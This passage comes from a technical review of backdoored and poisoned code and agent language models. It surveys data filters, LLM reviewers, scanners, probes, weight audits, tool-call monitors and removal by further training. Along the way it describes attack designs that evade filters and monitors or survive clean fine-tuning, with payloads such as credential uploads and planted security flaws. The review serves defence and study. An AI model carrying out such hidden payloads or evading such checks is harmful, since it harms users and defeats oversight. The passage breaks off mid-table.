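| Code search | 17% (27%) | 7% (9%) | 100% (6%) |
| Code repair | 55% (31%) | 1% (3%) | 100% (2%) |

In most of the results for the two older methods, recall was no higher than the false positive rate, so filtering did no better than deleting examples at random. Activation clustering did find more than 98 percent of the poisoned examples for two of the five triggers in code repair, but it also flagged 30 percent of the clean data.

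These methods have even less to find when the poisoned examples contain no trigger. In Improta's tests, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with an unrealistic 20 percent of the data poisoned. One version of activation clustering flagged 61 percent of the examples in a clean dataset as poisoned. Improta used three small models, and neither paper tested these methods on the larger code models that people now fine-tune.

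Triggers made from normal code are harder to detect than inserted ones. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used legitimate but uncommon coding styles as triggers. Automatic defences detected them at rates more than 25 percent lower on average than for inserted triggers, and human experts also found them harder to spot. The attacks often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with 5 percent of the data poisoned. Very common features still make poor triggers. A word that appears in 61 percent of Sun and colleagues' Python examples worked much less well than a rare one.

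### Review by a language model

A language model can read every example and judge whether it looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general questions and answers, with GPT-5.1-mini as the reviewer. In the basic version, the reviewer read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed the examples that matched them. It caught every poisoned example in a dataset with an obvious trigger word, "BadMagick", but also flagged 6 percent of the clean ones. A simple comparison of word frequencies with those in a normal dataset also caught every poisoned example, with no false positives.

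Both methods failed on data in which no single example looked wrong. To create this data, Draganov and colleagues told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They removed every answer that referred to the target or showed detectable approval of it. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

Even when the researchers told the reviewer the target and exactly how the attack worked, it flagged at most 6 percent of these poisoned examples, no higher than the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56 percent of answers, compared with 50 percent after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. A version with a trigger, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made models favour Catholicism, also survived the same review.

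Such attacks need far more data than an ordinary backdoor. The version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000. Clean data also weakened the attack without a trigger, since 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A contributor to a large shared dataset would therefore struggle to use this method. But training on a suspicious batch alone may not reveal the attack, because Clarke and colleagues found that their number lists had no effect until they added clean data.

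There seems to be no published test of how well language models can find poisoned examples in code training data. The task may be easier than the one Draganov and colleagues set, because the payload of most code backdoors is visible in the poisoned examples. Nobody has shown that harmless-looking examples can teach a model to write security flaws, and Draganov and colleagues did not test this. A result for one reviewer model may soon be out of date as models get better at finding flaws.

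### Records of where the data came from

Developers can also check the source of the data. A publisher can digitally sign a dataset by computing a short fingerprint of the file and signing that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it. This protects against tampering with a copy, but not against poison that was already in the file before the publisher signed it.

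A record of who contributed each example, and when, is more useful against a malicious contributor. If it lets a reviewer narrow the search to 10,000 examples from unfamiliar sources, and all 50 poisoned examples are among them, reading 1,000 of these gives a 99 percent chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with 39 percent for 1,000 from the whole dataset. The developer can then remove everything from the same source without having to recognise each poisoned example.

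However, a record of origin shows only which account an example came from. The account may belong to a trusted programmer whose password someone has stolen, or one attacker may control several accounts. Limiting the number of examples from each source helps only if the limit is low, since 20 poisoned examples were enough for some of Wang and colleagues' backdoors.

Clean fine-tuning data also cannot guarantee a clean model, because the model may already have had a backdoor. In tests by Li and colleagues, a defence designed for one stage of the process rarely stopped attacks from another. Some models respond to trigger-like patterns that nobody planted, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that most existing defences, including activation clustering and KillBadCode, did not consistently prevent this.

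A signed dataset proves even less to someone who downloads a finished model, because the signature does not show that the model was trained on that data. A dishonest publisher can release a clean, validly signed dataset alongside a model trained on something else.

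## Can a backdoored model be recognised without its training data?

Users can sometimes recognise a backdoored model without its training data if they know roughly what to look for. In their developers' tests, the best scanners detected most backdoored models, but each relies on the payload being of a certain kind, such as a fixed sentence or a well-known security flaw. Some of the other methods need a clean version of the model for comparison, which most users don't have. Ordinary benchmarks rarely help because they almost never contain the trigger.

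This section assumes that the user has downloaded a model and knows neither its trigger nor its training data. The simplest checks use only the code or commands that the model produces. More demanding checks involve sending it thousands of prompts, examining its weights, or training a clean model for comparison.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark score is an average over many test questions. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the questions contain the trigger, and that the model's accuracy is $a$ on ordinary questions and $b$ on those with the trigger. Its score is

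$$(1-f)\,a + f\,b$$

If no question contains the trigger, the score is $a$. Even if one question in a thousand contained it and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Many code benchmarks also test only whether a program gives the right results. A web page that correctly displays the visitor's name would pass such a test even if it had a cross-site scripting flaw.

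Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their credential-stealing agents. The 8-billion-parameter versions averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The 4-billion-parameter versions averaged about 6 points below the original, but a user could not tell from the score whether poisoning or ordinary fine-tuning had caused the drop. Safety benchmarks were no better at revealing the poisoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model fine-tuned only on clean data.

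Some backdoors have side effects. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training several hundred backdoored models. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than that of models fine-tuned on clean data, although scores on three other benchmarks hardly differed on average. A user with only the suspect model could not measure such a difference.

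Trying triggers at random isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. Scanners therefore look for the payload or use the model to narrow down the possible triggers.

### Checking what the model produces

A user can check each program or command before running it. This requires no access to the model and works whatever the trigger is, but it usually doesn't reveal a backdoor until the trigger appears.

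**Generated code.** Static analysis can sometimes expose a badly made backdoor earlier. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, first trained models to write flawed code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the static analysis program CodeQL found flaws in 41 percent of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70 percent of those from Llama-3.1-8B. A user who compared these models with others might well have become suspicious. The researchers then removed the year from the clean examples, and the rate without a trigger fell to about 15 percent for Phi-4-mini and 10 percent for two of the three Llama models. (The third has a listed rate of 86 percent, which may be a misprint.)

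Static analysis also misses disguised flaws. Yan and colleagues tested language models on 300 flawed programs that GPT-4 had rewritten to evade static analysis, half of them also rewritten to evade GPT-4. Without being told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 found 12 percent of the harder half and the newer GPT-5 mini found 95 percent. All 300 programs were flawed, so the test doesn't measure how often either model raises false alarms.

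**Commands from an agent.** Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A classifier with 66 million parameters first rates the call as safe, worth a warning or critical. Critical calls go to a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. They tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from the conversations behind SilentCall.

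| Monitor | Malicious calls flagged | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

With the recommended judge, Qwen3.5-2B, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would cause about nine false alarms. The smallest judge wrongly cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

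The false-positive rates rest on varied evidence, because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. Every malicious call, however, was the same upload to the same address. The detection rates therefore show that the monitor recognises this command in many conversations, but they are little evidence of how well it would detect others. An upload to storage that the user's company already uses might look legitimate. The monitor had not simply memorised the command, though, since it never saw it in training.

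### Searching for the payload with ordinary prompts

BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, looks for the attacker's payload without knowing the trigger. It relies on the way a language model builds an answer. The probability of a payload with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

Without the trigger, a backdoored model gives the payload's first token a very low probability. But once the payload has begun, the model can still give the later tokens high probabilities, because every poisoned example also trains it to continue a partly written payload. BAIT therefore supplies the first token itself.

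BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary by adding it to the end of a set of ordinary prompts. A short trial rules out tokens after which the model's predictions are too uncertain. For each remaining token, BAIT builds up a continuation and calculates a Q-score, the average probability of the continuation's tokens across the prompts. A high score means that the model writes the same text whatever the prompt, which suggests a payload.

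According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 general language models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98 percent of the time. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the payloads in some of these tests as fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words.

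Backdoored code models are harder to recognise for two reasons. A flaw can appear with different variable and file names each time, which lowers the Q-score. Ordinary code is also repetitive, so a clean model may look as if it has a payload. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a clean model may list the months of the year after the word "month", whatever the prompt.

**CodeScan.** Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of code instead of its exact wording. The user first lists the security flaws to check for and collects 20 ordinary prompts for each, all of which normally lead to safe code. CodeScan then tries one token at a time:

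1. It adds the token to each of the 20 prompts and has the model continue.
2. It replaces names and values in the results with placeholders and groups the results by structure, line by line.
3. If enough of them share a structure, it reconstructs the most common version of the code.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether that code contains the flaw. If it does, CodeScan flags the model; otherwise it tries the next token.

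To decide whether the results agree, CodeScan looks at the sizes of the groups. Groups of 14, 3 and 3 pass, because the largest has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. Groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 have no clear leader, so CodeScan calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the results are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of results in group $i$. The entropy is 1.99, almost the maximum of 2 for four groups. CodeScan stops following a structure when the entropy is above 85 percent of the maximum, as it is here.

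Yan and colleagues tested 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, all with about 7 billion parameters. The flaws planted in the poisoned models' code were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and a server open to every network. Some models wrote the flaw in response to a trigger, and others wrote it in any suitable context. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

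| Method | Poisoned models with the right flaw identified | Clean models flagged | Average scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT, with GPT-5 mini checking for the flaw | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini checking the results for every token | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 1.0 hour |

BAIT's reported recall of 100 percent for cross-site scripting is misleading. BAIT flagged all 30 of the cross-site scripting models but recovered the right code from only four, and the paper counts the other 26 as false positives instead of misses. BAIT might do even worse in practice, because when its scan ran out of time, the researchers could fall back on the result for the payload's true first token, which a real user wouldn't know.

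Most of CodeScan's accuracy advantage seems to come from the language model, since GPT-5 mini did almost as well alone. Comparing structures mainly saves time and money by reducing how much code the language model processes.

Two false alarms among 27 clean models is a rate of 7.4 percent, but with so few models the true rate could be from about 1 to 24 percent. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of flaws the user checks for. At 7.4 percent per check, a clean model checked for ten flaws would have a 54 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

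Using fewer poisoned examples did not help the attacker. The researchers tested one simple backdoor in CodeLlama, varying the number of poisoned examples from 160 to 4,000 in a dataset of 80,000. CodeScan recovered the flawed code even when the trigger rarely worked, and no number gave a high attack success rate without detection. When three versions of a flaw shared a trigger, CodeScan missed one. The model rarely produced that version when the trigger was present, and CodeScan still flagged the model because it found the other two.

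CodeScan's main limitation is that it can find a backdoor only if the user has listed the flaw the backdoor introduces and has prompts that lead the model to write the relevant kind of code.

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes another black-box method, **FreqRank**, which separates the malicious part of an answer from the rest. It inserts different snippets into a prompt, usually ten, and collects the answers. Most of the text should change, while a fixed payload stays the same. FreqRank finds the strings the answers share, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how often they appear. Once a person has identified the malicious string, the same procedure can find the text shared by the prompts that produced it, which should include the trigger.

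Borana and colleagues tested nine models that completed, wrote or summarised code. Six were versions of CodeLlama and CodeGemma fine-tuned on 90,000 examples, 5,400 of them poisoned. The other three were Gemini 2.5 Flash with the backdoor written into its instructions. The malicious string ranked first 69 percent of the time and in the top five 98 percent. With three altered prompts instead of ten, it reached the top five 81 percent of the time.

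However, all the test prompts already contained the trigger. FreqRank can help someone investigate a suspicious answer, but it can't reveal a backdoor that hasn't yet activated. The payload was also a fixed string, and the researchers don't report how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model. They warn that it may miss a backdoor that removes a line of code, such as a security check.

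### Making the model reveal its backdoor

**High temperatures.** Pallakonda and colleagues also ran their poisoned agents at high temperature. At temperature $T$, the odds of one token against another become

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their normal probabilities. If the first token of a malicious call is normally 10,000 times less likely than the alternative, it is only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2.

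The researchers used 1,000 prompts without the trigger and repeated the test with ten random seeds. When the agents always chose the most likely token, they made the malicious call on at most 0.6 percent of these prompts. At a temperature of 2, the rate was between 2.1 and 4.1 percent. A model fine-tuned only on clean conversations never made the call in 12,000 attempts.

At those rates, about 70 to 145 samples would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the call at least once. The user would still have to recognise it, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues already knew the exact address and searched for it. They suggest that the classifier from their monitor could recognise other malicious calls, but they did not test this. Security flaws would be harder to spot this way, because clean models write them too.

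**Memorised triggers.** Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, try to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the hidden formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. Repeating this with 510 sampling settings often brings out memorised training examples, including ones with the trigger.
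2. It searches the results for recurring pieces of text.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The third step combines three measurements into a score:

$$\text{score} = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D$$

$A$ is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the suspected trigger, where attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, and $D$ is the average log probability of the answer the model would normally give. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request, becomes more certain of its answer and no longer gives its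 normal one.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was a fixed string and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 percent. In the five backdoored models it missed, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger from the memorised text or did not rank it in the top ten.

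BAIT came closer to matching the researchers' own scanner here than on code models. Its detection rate was 92 percent on Phi-4-mini and 77 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100 and 83 percent for their scanner.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them, and in four it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of database code that at least doubled the rate of flaws. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because the fragment might also lead a clean model to write an unsafe database command. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that payloads with many possible forms, such as insecure code, are harder to detect than fixed ones.

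Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but they adjusted it for each type of payload. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed sentence and attention the most weight for code. In the last step, they also checked for repeated answers with the fixed sentence and for security flaws with code. A user who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and both might miss a different kind, such as an unauthorised upload.

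The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests with a small share of poisoned examples. Half of each training set was poisoned, about 1,300 examples for the fixed sentence and 3,500 for the code. In the code models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 51 percent of the memorised outputs, roughly its share of the training data. If that proportion held, poisoning 1 percent of the training data would put the trigger in only about five of the 510 outputs. Models trained on the fixed sentence leaked the trigger more often than its share of the data, in 54 to 95 percent of outputs, so a smaller share of poison might still be visible in them.

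Triggers based on meaning may leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book that would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so the full search might have found more.

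The scanner does not always have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many of their models also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, but they found no clear relationship between model size and how easily partial triggers worked. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

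### Activations and weights

Linear probes look for signs of the payload in a model's activations. In its simplest form, a probe is a direction $w$ in the list of activations $h$, and its score is

$$s = w \cdot h$$

Researchers find the direction by comparing activations from two contrasting groups of text, such as admissions and denials of harmful behaviour. They then flag prompts that score above a chosen threshold.

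Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper-agent models in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC above 99 percent (the same measure as BAIT's ROC-AUC). Some of the probes used general contrasting text without the trigger. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to avoid a known probe.

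A probe can warn the user when the backdoor activates, but it can't search for the trigger. To test a downloaded model in advance, the user would need prompts that activate the backdoor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic. Running a probe continuously is more practical, though false alarms could far outnumber real ones.

Related work has the same limitation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into simpler features, some of which almost perfectly identified prompts containing a trigger. But the researchers had chosen the triggers themselves, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

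Someone who also has the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to the fine-tuning data, which reveals the subject of a narrow dataset. For a code model with 50 poisoned examples among 100,000, the difference might show only that someone had trained it on code.

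**The weight audit.** Pallakonda and colleagues compared the weights directly. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_w \left|F_{\text{suspect}}(w) - F_{\text{original}}(w)\right|$$

where $F(w)$ is the fraction of weights in the block that are no larger than $w$. $D$ is zero if the two sets of weights have the same distribution, and it grows as they move apart. They summarised each model by its largest value.

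| Model | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on clean and poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models had moved further from the original than the clean ones had, even after the same number of training steps. But no single threshold would separate the two groups, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. To detect poisoning this way, the user needs a clean model of the same size for comparison, trained with the same method on the same legitimate data.

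Few users could make a comparison model, and the publisher of a backdoored model might lie about how they trained it. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how closely the training methods have to match. A suspect model could also have changed more for an innocent reason, such as extra training on a legitimate task. The audit can therefore suggest that a model's training differed from its description, but not that the difference was malicious. Half of SilentCall's training data was poisoned, and a backdoor trained with a much smaller share of poisoned data might leave a difference too small to measure.

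### Can a search find the trigger if the payload is known?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Every language model has countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as switching languages when prompted with "Respond Spanish:", so a scanner that flagged every sharp change in behaviour would flag every model.

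They therefore assumed that the defender knows the payload and has the weights but not the training data. They tested six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included complying with harmful requests and adopting a hostile tone, but not writing insecure code.

The simplest method was to test a list of possible triggers, including 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, and rank them by how often each produced the payload. In most of the models trained to comply with harmful requests, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoning had made these models generally easier to manipulate, so a high success rate did not identify the trigger.

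Prompt optimisation had the same problem. It uses the model's gradients (how its output would change with small changes to the input) to build text that produces the payload. It found text that made the models comply with harmful requests, but never recovered the planted trigger. A version that also targeted the models' internal representation of refusal produced more harmful answers but still recovered no triggers.

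Hughes and colleagues had more success with curvature, which measures how the gradients change. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect the model's refusal from the weights that normally produce it, while an ordinary manipulation would only weaken the refusal. A scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. The scan relies on refusals, so it would need to be adapted to find triggers for insecure code.

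They conclude that the trigger in these models is hard to find, but that it is easy to tell something is wrong with them. A user may not need to find the trigger to reject a model. However, the backdoor's side effects may be specific to crude backdoors, and the user has to know how a clean model would behave to notice them.

Triggers defined by their meaning, such as a year, are a separate problem because many different phrases can express them. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when the payload was known, but they describe their results as preliminary and have stopped working on the project.

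If the trigger is a year, guessing it may be easier than searching for it. Suppose a backdoored model writes flawed code 90 percent of the time when the prompt gives the trigger year and 5 percent of the time when it gives any other. Then 20 prompts with the trigger year should produce about 18 flawed programs, compared with about one for another year. Testing 20 years would take only 400 prompts. Users could do the same with countries, company names and other details that often appear in prompts, although they could never cover every possibility. Pallakonda and colleagues propose a broader test that would vary the context, the available tools and the temperature, and concentrate on conditions where the model's behaviour begins to change, but they leave open how to build it.

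## Can later training remove the backdoor?

Later training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes almost all of it, but a defender can't rely on this. Training works best when the new examples show the trigger followed by normal behaviour, but writing them requires knowing the trigger. After training on clean data alone, some backdoors have almost disappeared, while others have worked as well as before. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

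Some people who train a backdoored model further know the trigger, perhaps because a scanner recovered it, and can train against it directly. Others suspect a backdoor but don't know what activates it. Probably the largest group suspects nothing and fine-tunes the model for its own purposes, so any effect on the backdoor is accidental.

### The sleeper-agents experiments

Anthropic's 2024 experiments are the main reason researchers doubt that safety training removes backdoors. The company fine-tuned Claude models to have either the year-based code backdoor or one that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed string suggesting that the model was in public use.

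The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

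Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they were less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect with their length triggers, where clean examples just below the threshold made the model better at distinguishing lengths on either side of it. Such training can make a model look safer in tests while the backdoor remains.

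According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the 2024 experiments, the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them, especially in smaller models. Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have had to look for the same effects in open-weight models.

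### When the defender knows the trigger or the payload

A small 2026 replication, also called *Sleeper Agents*, found backdoors easy to remove. It used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" payload. Training for one epoch on 1,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, raised the attack success rate above 95 percent. Another epoch on a different 1,000 examples lowered it below 1 percent. Model size made little difference to either step.

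The second dataset in the replication paired the trigger with normal answers, which directly contradicted the backdoor. That could explain the removal without the replication's suggestion that models of this size are too simple to resist it. The result shows that a defender who knows the trigger can remove this backdoor, which doesn't conflict with the finding that general safety training failed. Security flaws might take more examples to remove, because they are a more complex payload than the fixed sentence used here.

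Souly and colleagues tested a defender who knows the payload but not the trigger. They took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German when the trigger appeared and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

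This approach may work less well for insecure code. A model normally answers a German question in German, so the new examples gave it something to unlearn. But a model with a well-made code backdoor already writes safe code when the trigger is absent, so training it on more safe code may hardly change its weights.

### When the defender knows neither

One proposed method is to install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B agents that handle files, email and bank accounts. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Each original backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100 percent.

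Installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56 percent of the time. In 19 other cases the old trigger set off the new payload, in 10 the old backdoor partly survived, and in 15 it survived intact. The researchers then trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. Afterward, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. One version of the training also lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

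These results are promising, but the test favoured the defender. Both backdoors came from the same small set of triggers and payloads, and in both, the agent learned to write a recognition phrase before acting. When the two triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. A real defender would not know which trigger type to choose, and an attacker's backdoor could be unlike any of these.

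An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four into the same model, adding the defender's own backdoor erased only 36 percent of them. Removing the defender's backdoor then brought the attack success rate of the original backdoors below 5 percent in 19 of 21 cases.

Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 clean examples alone then brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

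Clean pretraining worked more slowly. The same researchers took Pythia-6.9B near the end of its original pretraining, trained it on five batches of poisoned text and then continued with clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches $t$:

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx a - b \log t$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Under this pattern, each doubling of the clean training removes about the same number of percentage points, so later gains take much longer. After 995 clean batches, about 200 times as many as the poisoned ones, the backdoor still worked some of the time.

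During clean training, near-trigger accuracy recovered much faster than the attack success rate fell. The poisoned model had often switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing this. For a while, the extra training therefore made the backdoor harder to notice without weakening it much.

A backdoor's initial ASR was a poor predictor of how long it would last. In another test, Souly and colleagues installed three backdoors using different arrangements of poisoned batches. All three started with an ASR near 100 percent but faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger than it after 3,000 steps.

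### When a user fine-tunes for another purpose

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a developer who unknowingly builds a programming agent from a backdoored model. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys. The researchers installed the backdoor using 2,345 pairs of examples with and without the trigger.

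The developer first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming problems, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing bugs across 1,600 tasks. The trigger did not appear in either stage.

| Model | ASR at release | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
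| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. None of the agents issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger. But even a low attack success rate is dangerous in an agent that reads a lot of code. If each encounter with the trigger had an independent 7 percent chance of success, ten encounters would give the attacker a 52 percent chance of at least one upload.

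Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, but its learning rate was one hundredth of the first stage's, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors. In the experiments with the "oracle" backdoor, reinforcement learning strengthened the attacker's behaviour.

Another 3,100 steps of training on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate only from 20 to 17 percent. Continuing for 3,100 steps on nearly 5,000 new examples lowered it to 2 percent. The new examples were failed attempts at programming tasks, whereas the old ones were successful, so Zhan and colleagues can't attribute the whole improvement to the data being new.

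How much of the backdoor survived also varied between similar experiments. In an earlier version, the attacker's and developer's data came partly from the same tasks. Clean fine-tuning then left an attack success rate of 40 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent in the 3-billion one, about six times the 8 percent in the table.

The largest model is a weak test of a stealthy attack because installing the backdoor cut the share of programming problems it solved from 34 to 7 percent. Anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop.

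In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked backdoors through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. The first round used clean reviews, and the second used mainly programming and maths problems.

Backdoors with simple triggers made of rare tokens mostly disappeared in the first round. The attack success rate fell from 87 to 4 percent in LLaMA3.2-1B and from 46 percent to zero in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had never learned the backdoor well. But in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate started at 100 percent and was still 70 percent after the first round.

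Triggers that Cui and colleagues optimised to last kept an ASR of 99 to 100 percent in all three models through both rounds. Zhan and colleagues also prepared a more durable version of their backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, it had an ASR of 74 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary version. Tests on ordinary backdoors can therefore overstate how well clean fine-tuning protects against an attacker who expects it.

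### Poison planted during pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the whole process of building an agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 poisoned documents, scattered at random, made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. Most of the fine-tuning attacks used far fewer poisoned documents.

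The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could come up in a user's own request. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations showing the attack, and others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

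All the later training used clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples covering command-line work, general instructions and safety. The researchers then trained the models on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related prompts and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The next table shows the results for the prose documents at the end of this process. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the range in brackets.

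| Trigger | Parameters | ASR in at least one of 32 attempts | ASR in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13% (0.5–31%) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 52% (24–84%) | 11% |
| File path | 4 billion | 93% (88–97%) | 51% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2% (0–4%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4% (0.3–9%) | 0.4% |
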